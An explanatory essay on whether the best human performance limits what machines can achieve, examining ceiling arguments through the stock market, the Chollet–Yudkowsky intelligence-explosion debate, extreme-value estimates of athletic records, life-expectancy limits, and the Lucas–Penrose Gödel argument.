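# Do the limits of human thinking tell us the limits of machine intelligence?

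## The argument from human limits and its missing premise

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do tasks for which people use their minds, such as playing chess, proving theorems or predicting prices. People have long disagreed about how far such machines can go, and those on all sides use the best human performance as a yardstick. People often reason that because nobody has ever managed some feat, no machine will manage it either, or a machine will get only slightly further than people did. This is a *ceiling argument*, an argument that machines cannot exceed some level, or cannot exceed it by much.

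The *human maximum* on a task is the best performance observed so far from a person or, where stated, a team. The *ceiling* is the best performance any system could reach with the same information and stated resources. *Headroom* is the gap between the two. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because even children can learn to play it perfectly. Chess turned out to have a lot, since programs kept improving for decades after a computer beat the world champion in 1997. The ceiling is usually unknown, so people are tempted to infer it from the human maximum, which is usually on record.

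### An argument about the stock market

To beat the stock market is to earn more than a fund that simply holds every share in an index, after allowing for risk. A short ceiling argument about it goes like this:

1. No person has reliably beaten the stock market by thinking.
2. Therefore no machine will reliably beat the stock market by thinking.

Some evidence supports the first line. *散户的外挂来了？* (2026), a Chinese article from 凤凰网 about amateurs who trade with AI, reports that most professional money managers fail to beat the market over the long run and that most day traders end up losing money. "Most" is weaker than "no person", which will matter below, but we can assume for now that the first line is true.

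The conclusion still does not follow. The premise is about people and the conclusion is about machines, and nothing connects them. Nobody infers from the weightlifting record that no crane will lift a car. To get from one line to the other, the argument needs a *linking premise*:

- Whatever stopped people from beating the market would also stop a machine.

With that premise added, the argument is valid, but its conclusion now depends on a premise that people who argue this way rarely write down. Whether the premise is true depends on why people fail, and there are several possible explanations.

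Perhaps prices already reflect all public information. Then neither a person nor a machine could profit from studying that information, and the linking premise would hold for any machine that relies on it. Or perhaps filings and price histories do contain profitable patterns, but people read too slowly and hold too few facts in mind at once to find them. Then the linking premise is false, since a machine need not share those weaknesses. Whichever is true, all investors together own the market, so before costs their average return is the market's return, and for every dollar one investor gains over the average, others fall short by a dollar. This prevents machines from all beating the market, but it doesn't prevent any one machine from doing so at the expense of slower traders.

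The human record would look much the same under each of these explanations. We cannot tell from it alone which is right, so the linking premise needs separate evidence.

There is some evidence about the market. Ed deHaan of Stanford and three colleagues built software that adjusted mutual funds' portfolios every quarter, using only public data. In a test on data from 1990 to 2020, covering more than 3,300 funds, the software outperformed 93% of the human managers, according to Benzinga's *Stanford's 'Terminator' AI Just Beat 93% Of Human Fund Managers*. The team found this hard to believe and spent twelve months looking for a mistake without finding one, as Walsh (2025) reported for Stanford. If the result is right, the managers missed profitable information in the public data, which fits the explanation that people read too slowly better than the explanation that there was nothing to find.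 But a test on past data is easier than real trading, because the simulated trades could not move prices and no rival was running the same program.

### Where the dispute comes from

The modern form of the dispute goes back to a 2017 exchange about the *intelligence explosion*, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

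François Chollet, the engineer who created the Keras deep-learning library, wrote an essay arguing against an intelligence explosion. His website lists it as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, dated 27 November 2017; others cite it with "impossibility" in the title. Much of the essay concerns the environments in which minds work and the bottlenecks they meet, but two passages are ceiling arguments. In one, Chollet reasons from the lives of people with very high IQs, who have not taken over the world. In the other, he observes that building an AI smarter than a person is taking the accumulated work of billions of brains, which no individual could do alone. He then asks whether future superhuman AIs will be able to develop AI greater than themselves, and answers, "No, no more than any of us can."

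Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that published the reply and studies the risks of advanced AI. He said the passage on individuals relies on a general rule, that the bounds of human variation show the bounds of cognitive power, and he called this rule false. His counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. He wrote that no person could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and then crushed the world's best players, but AlphaGo Zero did both in three days.

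The passage about billions of brains rests on a broader rule that if human civilization puts great effort into a problem and gets only so far, no single agent will get much further. Yudkowsky offered Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as a counterexample. He argued that anyone who relies on a special case in which either rule holds must specify that case and explain why we should believe the rule holds there. For example, he asked why, if the rule failed for Go, we should use it to infer that a machine cannot "eat the stock market" because no human has.

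This counterexample refutes the unrestricted linking premise, because that premise is a universal claim, but it doesn't refute narrower versions. Go and chess have fixed rules, and a program can easily practise them millions of times, so a defender could say that the linking premise fails for tasks like these and holds for messier ones. Mukunda (2026) draws a similar distinction in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. He argues that AI has done well in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting because they offer plentiful data, fast feedback and clear right and wrong answers. He puts financial markets in the same group as mathematics, which is a problem for the example above, because someone who accepts his distinction should expect machines to do well in the market.

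Yudkowsky also made a subtler point, about how much the human record counts as evidence even when nobody treats it as proof. One can easily imagine worlds, he wrote, in which a brain a hundred times larger and a million times faster than that of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve a great deal, and in which von Neumann himself is still no more impressive than he was in ours. Bayes' rule puts this exactly. Let E be the observation that the best human thinkers got as far as they did and no further. Then

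odds(near : far | E) = odds(near : far) × P(E | near) / P(E | far)

where "near" means that the ceiling lies close to the human maximum and "far" means that it lies well above. All human brains have about the same size and design, so we should expect their best performances to bunch together whether the ceiling is near or far. The last fraction is then close to 1, and E barely shifts the odds. It would shift them more if people had attacked a task with many quite different methods and tools and all of these had stalled at the same place.

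### Three claims about limits

People who say that intelligence has limits may mean that performance on some task has a finite ceiling, C; that C is close to the human maximum, H; or that C is below D, the lowest performance at which a machine could do serious harm. The second and third claims each imply the first, but the first implies neither of them, and they don't imply each other.

Almost everyone accepts that a ceiling exists. Yudkowsky wrote that even the smartest mind could not expand faster than light and would eventually run out of atoms and usable energy. The mistake is to treat this as support for one of the other claims. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Kelly (2017) argues that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, so reason is presumably finite too. He then asks for evidence that people have not already reached the top: "Why can't we be at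 the maximum?" We may be, but a finite ceiling could lie anywhere at or above the human maximum, and a lack of evidence that it is far away does not show that it is close.

Anyone who claims that the ceiling is near needs a reason that bears on how far away it is. Chollet has more recently offered one, in a post that Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. He describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value, and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, until at some point the ball is already nearly round. Whether human minds are already that close to the best possible value is a substantive question, and it bears directly on whether the ceiling is near.

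Yudkowsky calls the inference from a finite limit to safety "bounded, therefore harmless". He points out that a supernova is not infinitely hot, yet a fireproof suit is no help against one. The level of ability at which harm begins also has no fixed relation to the human maximum. Chess programs play far better than any human and endanger nobody, while a system with no remarkable skill can do a lot of damage. In August 2012 an automated trading system at the firm Knight Capital ran out of control and, according to 凤凰网, lost $440 million in less than an hour.

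### What to settle before judging

The claim that no machine will beat the market is less definite than it sounds. It leaves open what counts as beating the market, which humans set the standard, how much time and equipment each side gets, and whether the claim is about the quality of the thinking or its effects in the world.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about what machines can do. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes an experiment in which a team at Tsinghua University had ten language models trade Chinese shares from the start of 2024 to April 2026. The team removed details that would identify the companies, so that the models could not rely on remembering which shares had gone up. The market index returned 36.9%, and five of the ten models beat it, about what coin-flipping might give. The best model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, returned 85.3%, while another, Kimi, lost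 24.2%. The researchers then isolated the part of each return that came from picking individual shares, removing the effect of broad tilts, for instance towards a certain type of company. On that measure Claude Opus 4.7 gained 0.2% and every other model lost, so almost none showed any skill at choosing shares. Newer models have come out since and may do better, but anyone who tests them will face the same choice of measure.

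Which humans we use for the comparison matters at least as much. The first premise of the stock market argument looks sound for the typical professional manager but false for the best team of people with software. Renaissance Technologies, the hedge fund company founded by the mathematician James Simons, uses computers to find patterns in prices. From 1988 to 2018, its Medallion fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees and never had a losing year. The finance professor Bradford Cornell, whose paper is the subject of Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*, calls this the ultimate counterexample to the hypothesis that markets are efficient. A book review from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, puts the average return at 69% before fees and 39% after them.

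If machines are compared with Medallion, the argument changes from "no person has beaten the market, so no machine will" to "no team has done much better than Medallion, so no machine will", which implies that the market can be beaten. Medallion's record is also an odd example of a limit of *human* thinking, since computers did a good part of the work. Once the human side of the comparison includes software, better software raises the human maximum, and a team that leaves nearly every decision to its programs is hard to tell apart from a machine.

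The AI results on stock picking need the same care. The Stanford program beat 93% of fund managers, but this does not show whether it would have beaten the best of them. In *From Man vs Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues built an "AI analyst" that beat the majority of human analysts at forecasting share prices. Its advantage was greatest where a company was complex and there was a lot of information about it. The human analysts stayed competitive where the work called for institutional knowledge, such as an understanding of a firm's intangible assets. This result also does not show whether the program would beat the best analysts, and comparing it with an analyst who works with such a program would be a separate test.

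Larger teams also aren't always stronger. Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum under four chess masters. People pool their thinking through speech and writing, which are slow, so for some tasks the best human performance comes from one person.

The comparison is only meaningful if time and resources are also fixed. Kelly points out, in a different context, that all general-purpose computation is in theory equivalent, given unlimited memory and time. A patient person with enough paper could therefore carry out any program by hand, and with no time limit the human maximum would equal the ceiling on every task that a computer can do. In practice deadlines matter, because a prediction of tomorrow's price is useless to a trader if it takes a century to work out.

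The last choice is between thinking and its effects. A machine might predict prices better than anyone and still be unable to own everything, because large purchases raise the prices the buyer has to pay. Mukunda gives a historical example. The laboratory at Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for only 4% of the cost of the project that built the atomic bomb, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Chollet makes a related point in an interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, that when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. These are reasons to doubt that better thinking brings proportionate results, but not to think that the best human thinking is near the limit for thinking itself. One can accept them and still reject every argument that it is. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) did something like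 this in the original debate, in *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He agreed with Chollet that individuals seldom owed their influence to intelligence alone, but held that a larger and faster population of even average minds would speed up scientific discovery.

Some sceptics don't argue from the human maximum. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates from data on AI progress that the feedback loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That estimate may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on a premise linking the limits of human minds to those of machines.

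### Whether intelligence is one quantity

So far the comparison has been of performance on a task, but many people ask whether a machine could be *more intelligent* than a human. A long-standing objection is that the question makes no sense, because intelligence is not a single quantity.

Kelly argued in 2017 that there is no single scale of intelligence with ants near the bottom, people higher up and machines about to pass them. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is hopeless at much else. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

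The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) state the objection more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are enormously many goals and environments, and there is no single correct way to weight them. One could build a model that gave every system a single score, but another model that was about as plausible would rank the systems differently. They also call "human-level" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people think less of an achievement, such as playing chess well, once a machine has matched it. It is vague because nobody knows how to weigh a machine's strengths against its failings. It may be unprincipled because it favours the tasks that humans happen to do well.

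*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) also distinguishes a ranking from an amount. Someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, because the score only places people relative to an average. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness has a similar defect. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

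Most of this seems right, but it is a problem for ceiling arguments as well as for predictions of superintelligence. If "smarter than humans" is meaningless, then "machines will never be smarter than humans" is meaningless too, and there is no human maximum of overall intelligence for machines to stay below.

The objection does not rule out comparisons on particular tasks, and the critics make such comparisons themselves. Kelly says that artificial minds already exceed ours in certain dimensions, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. A commenter in the online discussion *Then what does “10x average adult human intelligence” mean?* suggests comparing error rates over a set of tasks, the time needed to finish a task, and the cost of doing it, none of which requires a number for intelligence. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*,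 part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that intelligence is not a simple scalar and that capabilities can hit bottlenecks, but argues that these bottlenecks need not be close to the human range. It points out that people far outperform chimpanzees even though animal intelligence is not a single scale either.

Brock's distinction also applies to measures of performance on particular tasks. The claim that machines cannot exceed people *by much* requires a measure on which distances are meaningful, such as percentage return. Rank among fund managers is not such a measure, because the gap between the best and the second best may be tiny or vast. A conclusion about one task also doesn't carry over to another without further argument, so a machine that beat Medallion would be little evidence about whether machines could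 cure cancer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring general ability from success on one kind of test, or general inability from one strange failure.

### An order of checks

A reader who meets a ceiling argument can take it apart in this order:

1. Replace "intelligence" with a task and a measure. If the claim is that machines will not win "by much", make sure that differences on the measure mean something.
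2. Name the human comparator, with its tools, its time and its information, and see whether the record is as the argument has it. "Most managers fail" is not "nobody has succeeded".
3. Decide whether the conclusion is that a ceiling exists, that it is near the human maximum, or that it is too low for harm. Evidence that a ceiling exists does not show that it is near, and evidence that it is near does not show that it is harmless.
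4. Write out the linking premise. Say what stopped people, and ask whether a machine would have the same trouble.
5. Try the linking premise on cases with a known answer, such as Go, or the advantage of humans over chimpanzees. If it would rule out something that has already happened, the argument suffers from *proving too much*, and its author has to restrict the premise and defend the restriction.
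6. Look for evidence about the ceiling that does not come from human scores, such as a mathematical bound or a measurement of how much of the outcome is chance.
7. Only then ask what better performance would change in the world, and what else, besides thinking, the change would require.

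## What the best human performance measures

The best human performance depends on how hard the task is, how many people tried it, what training and tools they had, and how human bodies and brains work. To find out what stopped people at some level, we need to know about these factors.

The marathon shows how much conditions can matter. Eliud Kipchoge of Kenya set a world record of 2:01:39 in Berlin in 2018. A year later he ran the distance in 1:59:40 in Vienna, in a carefully orchestrated event that could not count as a record (Simon Angus, *Kenya’s Sawe breaks the two‑hour barrier*, Monash Lens). His fastest official time was 2:01:09, so most of the difference presumably came from how the Vienna event was arranged.

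Mental skills depend on conditions too. In his MIRI reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky pointed out that Go masters learn from a huge number of past games and grow up playing against people stronger than themselves. He would not expect even the most talented person to beat a professional of the lowest rank after reinventing the game alone. The best human play therefore partly measures what earlier players worked out and passed on.

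### More people, higher records

Suppose that scores on a task follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If we draw N people at random, the expected score of the best one depends on N:

| People drawn | Best, in standard deviations above average | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 138 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 173 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 | 196 |

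The task is the same in every row. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes the point without the arithmetic. The best person in a village of 100 will lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. Someone who had only met the villagers might take 138 for the limit of what is possible.

How close the best human performance comes to the human limit depends on how many people have seriously tried. A great many have tried at chess, but only a few dozen may have worked on an obscure branch of mathematics, and the best of so few is probably further from what humans could achieve.

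The bell curve has no upper end, so this model has no ceiling. But once the population is large, further growth barely raises the record. Doubling the population from 8 billion to 16 billion would raise the expected best by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The expected gap between the best and the second best also shrinks, from about 0.36 standard deviations among 100 people to about 0.15 among 8 billion. A record that has hardly moved and a tight group at the top, which are often taken as signs of a ceiling, can therefore both occur without one.

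Real scores may not follow a bell curve so far from the average, and nobody can check this by studying ordinary people. It makes more sense to study the best performers directly.

### Estimating where the human range ends

Extreme-value statistics is the study of very rare events by way of slightly less rare ones. Insurers use it to estimate the damage from burst dykes and air disasters. The method starts with a high threshold, u, and ignores every score below it. For a wide class of distributions, the share of the remaining scores that beat the threshold by more than x is roughly

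(1 + γx/a)^(−1/γ)

where a is a scale and γ, the *shape parameter*, describes how quickly the scores thin out. If γ is negative, the share reaches zero at a finite distance above the threshold, and the distribution has an endpoint:

endpoint = u + a/|γ|

If γ is positive, the share never reaches zero, however large x becomes. The bell curve, for which γ is zero, has no endpoint either. So the first step is to find the sign of γ, which researchers can estimate from the top few per cent of scores.

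The estimated endpoint is sensitive to γ, because γ is in the denominator. If γ is −0.1 instead of −0.2, the endpoint is twice as far above the threshold. *Ultimate Records in Athletics using Extreme Value Theory*, a bachelor's thesis (Gruisen, 2017), tested several estimators on simulated samples of 5,000 scores in which γ was −0.20. One estimator gave a 95% confidence interval for γ from −0.48 to 0.12. That interval includes zero, so the estimate was not enough to tell whether an endpoint existed.

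The econometricians John Einmahl and Jan Magnus applied the method to 28 athletics events in *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (2006). A Tilburg University press release gives some of their early estimates. They estimated from the personal bests of 970 men that the fastest possible time for the 100 metres was, in theory, 9.29 seconds, when the record was 9.77. They also estimated, from the personal bests of 1,546 male marathon runners, that the marathon record could fall by at most 49 seconds.

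Later estimates for the men's 100 metres have varied considerably. Einmahl and Sander Smeets estimated a limit of 9.51 seconds in *Ultimate 100m World Records Through Extreme-Value Theory* (2009), and three years later they lowered it to 9.36, according to Univers' *UvT-econometricians* (2012). The most careful estimate so far is Einmahl and He's, in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (2025). They used 25,244 times by 5,618 men, taking up to five annual bests from each runner, and allowed for some athletes being consistently faster than others. They estimated γ at about −0.20 and the endpoint at 9.56 seconds, with a 95% confidence bound of 9.49. The estimated endpoint is only 0.02 seconds below Usain Bolt's record of 9.58.

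The marathon estimate fared worse. The 49 seconds were measured from a record of 2:04:55, listed as the best time of 2003 in Marathon Handbook's *Men's World And National Yearly Marathon Best-Time Trends*, so the supposed limit was about 2:04:06. Haile Gebrselassie beat it in 2008 by running 2:03:59, according to Marathon Handbook's *Fastest Marathon Time*. In London in April 2026, Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30, more than four and a half minutes faster than the limit. World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026) confirms the record.

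Einmahl and Magnus had allowed for some of this. They defined their ultimate record as what is possible "given today's knowledge, material (shoes, suits, equipment), and drugs laws", and marathon running has changed since, partly because of new shoes. *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2021) uses extreme-value theory to estimate their effect on the fastest times. In the London race, the first three men all beat the old record, and Mark Connick of Queensland University of Technology notes that the runner-up, Yomif Kejelcha, was in his first marathon. Better conditions seem a more likely explanation than three exceptional talents in one race. But the new shoes came years after Gebrselassie's run, so the original estimate may have been too cautious.

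Other methods have also had trouble with the marathon. Angus fits a curve to the history of the record, assuming that gains become harder over time, and takes the time the curve approaches in the long run as the limit. His estimate was 1:58:05 in 2019. He lowered it to 1:55:40 in 2023 and to 1:54:00 after Sawe's run. An estimated limit that falls each time runners get closer to it is not much use, and Angus himself warns that new records strongly affect his forecasts.

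Even if the 100-metre estimate is exactly right, it applies only to human sprinters with present training, equipment and rules. A cheetah can cover the distance in about six seconds. The endpoint is the best that people like those in the sample could do under the same conditions, so it lies somewhere between the human maximum and the ceiling. Extreme-value statistics can show that the human maximum is close to the endpoint, but not how far the endpoint is from the ceiling. A ceiling argument about machines works only if both gaps are small.

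### Announced limits on life expectancy

The highest average life expectancy of any country at a given time is a kind of human record, and researchers have been announcing limits to it for a century. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group in the United States could reach with the knowledge of the time, and calculated from these rates that average life expectancy could not exceed 64.75 years. *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) points out that non-Maori women in New Zealand, a country for which Dublin had no data, had already reached 65.93 years in 1921.

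In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued that people aged 50 should not expect to live more than another 35 years unless someone found a way to control ageing itself. Japanese women's life expectancy at 50 passed that limit in 1996. Oeppen and Vaupel found that the limits published from 1928 to 1990 were exceeded, on average, five years after publication. The record was poor, but this average makes it look slightly worse than it was because it leaves out some more recent limits that had not been exceeded by 2002.

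Oeppen and Vaupel also had a better argument than a list of failed predictions, because it bears on how far away the limit is. Female life expectancy in the leading country had risen from about 45 years in 1840 to almost 85, at a steady rate of nearly three months a year. They reasoned that the rise should be slowing if life expectancy were close to a maximum, and it was not.

Gains in life expectancy have since slowed. Olshansky and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 with data from 1990 to 2019. They found that average life expectancy had risen in long-lived countries while maximum lifespan had not changed, and concluded that large increases in life expectancy are unlikely this century (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now*, 2024). They wrote that further radical life extension in these countries "remains implausible" unless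 new technologies address ageing itself (Scientific American, *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*).

A second team, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, followed people by year of birth in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*. Among people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the best-performing countries rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. For those born from 1939 to 2000, the team forecasts gains 37% to 52% smaller. The Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* explains that falling death rates among the young drove the earlier gains, and that these rates are now so low that they have little room to improve. Because a death rate cannot fall below zero, this is the kind of reason an argument for a ceiling needs, but it limits only one source of gains.

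By Oeppen and Vaupel's own test, a nearby limit to life expectancy is more likely than it was in 2002, though it is hard to say how much more likely. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* reports that in the 1960s many people thought the possible gains were exhausted because infectious diseases had almost gone. Then deaths from heart disease fell sharply. Northern Italy, Switzerland and parts of Spain are still making progress today. Progress would slow near a limit, but it would also slow if an old source of gains ran out before a new one arrived.

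Dublin set his limit on life expectancy assuming no "radical innovations", and Olshansky set his assuming no breakthroughs against ageing. Such a limit may be sensible for planning pensions, but nobody can use a similar one to argue that machines will stop where people did, because a new kind of mind is the sort of innovation it excludes.

### Peaks that somebody later passed

The AI Futures Project uses a similar history to dispute a claim about forecasting. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams with simple software. They reasoned that chance determines much of the outcome and that people are already about as accurate as chance allows.

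The AI Futures Project agrees that there is a limit but sees no reason to place it at the human level. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor would have set the peak too low if they had been writing in earlier years. In 1980 they would have named professional pundits, in 2010 individual *superforecasters* (people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had identified as unusually accurate), and in 2020 teams of superforecasters working without software.

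Broken records show that the ceiling wasn't at any of the old records, but it could still be just above the newest one. People approaching a ceiling will break one record after another wherever it is, so we should expect a string of broken records in either case. Sprinters broke the 100-metre record many times before 2009, and Einmahl and He still estimate that there is almost no room left for improvement. The essay compares believing in a human-level ceiling to seeing the fastest person run at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. The essay is right that the fastest runner's speed isn't the limit for everything that moves, but it is quite plausible that the limit for human runners is not far above the record.

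The sizes of successive improvements are more informative than the number of records. Suppose that forecasters' average error has fallen from 30 to 24 to 21 to 20. Each figure is a new record, but the improvements are 6, 3 and 1, which suggests a limit not much below 20. Equal improvements, such as from 30 to 26 to 22 to 18, would not suggest a nearby limit. The AI Futures Project doesn't give such figures, and it concedes that the room for improvement in forecasting "may not be very much".

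The history of forecasting gives some reason to doubt that the present record is the limit, mainly because of how forecasts improved. Tetlock found better forecasters by measuring accuracy, which hardly anybody had done before. Others found better ways to combine forecasts, and others wrote software. The earlier records therefore depended on the methods of their day as well as on how predictable the world is. Inferring a limit from the current record alone has failed several times. Narayanan and Kapoor have a further reason, the role of chance, which has to be judged on evidence about chance.

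### How strongly a record counts

A human record is evidence for a nearby ceiling only if that record would be less likely if the ceiling were far higher. Bayes' rule compares the two cases with the *likelihood ratio*, P(E | near) / P(E | far), where E is the record. The further this ratio is above 1, the more the record favours a nearby ceiling.

Suppose that "near" means no more than 5% above the current record and "far" means at least double it, and that, leaving aside anything in between, we begin by thinking the two equally likely. The probabilities in this table are invented:

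| Observation | Probability if near | Probability if far | Likelihood ratio | Chance of "near" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody beats the record for ten years | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Teams with very different methods and far more time all stop within 1% of the record | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 96% |
| A new tool raises the record by 3% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% |

In the first row, which is the usual ceiling argument, a long wait raises the chance of a nearby ceiling only from 50% to 60%. The argument feels convincing because a long wait is very likely if the ceiling is near, but it is also fairly likely if the ceiling is far, because people keep using similar brains and methods. Stalled teams are less likely than a long wait even if the ceiling is near, but they are much better evidence, because it would be a strange coincidence for such different teams to stop at the same place with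 plenty of room above them.

People will disagree about the numbers, but writing them down shows where they disagree, which is usually in the column for "far". Someone who says that a record proves a ceiling has in effect put a figure close to zero in that column, and we can ask them why.

We can also easily count the same evidence twice. If ten research groups fail at a problem, we may multiply ten likelihood ratios only if the groups would have failed independently had the ceiling been far above the best human performance. If the groups learned from the same textbooks and try the same technique, their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

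### Signs that the task sets the record

A few observations would be surprising if there were a lot of headroom, and so point to the task itself:

- The best performers are closer together than their numbers alone would explain, especially if they came to the task by different routes.
- Extra time does not help. A player with a day for each move does no better than one with a minute.
- Neither does extra training, or training of a different kind.
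- A team does no better than its best member.
- New tools leave the record where it was.

Noughts and crosses passes all of these tests. Two careful children draw every game, and they would still draw if we gave them a week, a coach and a computer. Strong checkers players also drew most of their games, and a computer proof later confirmed that perfect play leads to a draw. The marathon fails badly, because better training, nutrition and shoes have all made runners faster.

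Bunching is the least reliable sign of a ceiling. Results that follow a bell curve bunch somewhat even without one, and people add to the bunching by aiming at the same targets. *Crowding at the Front of the Marathon Packs* examines finishing times in the Boston, Chicago and New York marathons from 2000 to 2007. In all three races, an unusually large number of runners finished in around three hours, and in Chicago and New York finishes also peaked at around four. Human physiology has no barrier at whole hours. The study also suggests that social factors may affect the gaps between the leading runners.

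A record can also stay unchanged when there is no limit, even if many more people are trying. Suppose that everyone who reaches 110 has an even chance of dying in each further year. Lifespan then has no maximum, but the number of people who reach 110 has to double to raise the expected record by one year. If that number grows slowly, the record can easily stay the same for decades.

The harder problem is that the human body alone can produce nearly all of these signs. The best sprinters take a little over a tenth of a second to react to the starting gun. Their times are close together, and a better coach or a larger team would make little difference. Yet an electronic sensor can respond to the same sound in less than a thousandth of a second, so the limit comes from ears, nerves and muscles, not from the task. Only the last sign on the list would have revealed this, and only with a tool that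 takes over the part of the job where people are slow, which better shoes do not. The equivalent for a mental task is to relieve people of whatever might be holding them back. If chemists with unlimited notes and instant search predict reactions no better than before, poor memory was probably not what limited them, though something else about the human brain still might be.

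## Whether the same reasoning would rule out human advantages

A human record seldom shows what stopped people, so the linking premise of a ceiling argument is hard to check directly. Applying the same reasoning to a case with a known answer is often easier. For example, we know that humans far outperform chimpanzees. If an argument about machines would equally show that humans can't do so, the argument has a fault somewhere, even if we can't yet say where.

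In his MIRI reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky asked why, if the smartest chimpanzees aren't building rockets, we can't infer that no human can walk on the Moon. He held that anyone who argues against superhuman general intelligence should answer a question of this kind.

### How to run the test

1. Write the argument out as premises and a conclusion, including the premises its author left unstated.
2. Substitute a known case. If the conclusion is that machines cannot go far beyond people, put people in place of machines and chimpanzees in place of people. If the conclusion is that machines cannot do something people do, just put people in place of machines.
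3. See whether the premises are still true and the conclusion is now false.
4. If so, ask for a further premise that is true of machines but not of the substitute, and for evidence of it.

A remark in Chollet's essay makes a good first example. He wrote that "a brain with smarter parts will have more trouble coordinating them", and he offered this as a reason why improving a mind's parts will not improve the mind very much. Written out, the argument is roughly:

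- A more intelligent system needs smarter parts.
- Smarter parts are harder to coordinate.
- Therefore no machine can be much more intelligent than a human.

After the substitution, the conclusion is that no human can be much more intelligent than a chimpanzee. The premises are as plausible as before, since a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and presumably has more to coordinate. But the conclusion is false, so the argument needs more than these premises.

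Chollet's conclusion depends on the relative sizes of two effects. Suppose that making a brain's parts a little smarter adds b to what the brain can do, and that the extra coordination takes away c. The brain improves whenever b is greater than c. Chollet's premise is only that c is greater than zero. His conclusion requires c to be at least as large as b for brains slightly better than ours, although c was smaller than b during the evolution from apes to humans.

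That could be true, but Chollet doesn't argue for it, and the evidence from evolution is slightly against it. Our ancestors' brains grew for millions of years, and Yudkowsky infers that the marginal returns to brain size were increasing over that period. This doesn't show what would happen beyond the human level, but it makes it a little surprising if coordination problems happened to offset the benefits just at that level.

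Chollet also suggested that very intelligent people may be more prone to certain mental illnesses because of this strain. Yudkowsky replied that he would expect exceptionally clever chimpanzees to have more neurological disorders too, because biological systems tend to break down outside the conditions they evolved for. Such disorders would not show that chimpanzees are near the limit of intelligence.

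### Gödel's theorem

An older argument comes from mathematical logic. A *formal system* is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system S that can handle simple arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that some statements in its language can be neither proved nor disproved in it. He showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in S". If G had a proof in S, G would be false and S would be inconsistent. Since S is consistent, G has no proof in S. That is what G means, so G is true.

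The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

- A machine has a fixed set of operations and starting assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system S.
- If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce G.
- A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
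- Therefore no machine can do everything a mind can do.

The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument further. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that if the argument succeeded, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle.

Turing (1950) had already considered an argument like this. He agreed that every particular machine has such limits, but noted that people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect does not. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that finding a question one machine can't answer doesn't show that people are superior to all machines, since another machine might answer it.

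Lucas had a reasonable answer to that last point. He was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are superior, so he needed to show only that every machine proposed as a model of the mind fails at something. Engineers could add G to their machine's axioms, but the improved machine would have a new unprovable sentence. The same would happen if they programmed it to keep adding such sentences indefinitely. This doesn't answer Turing's main point, that people may have the same kind of limit.

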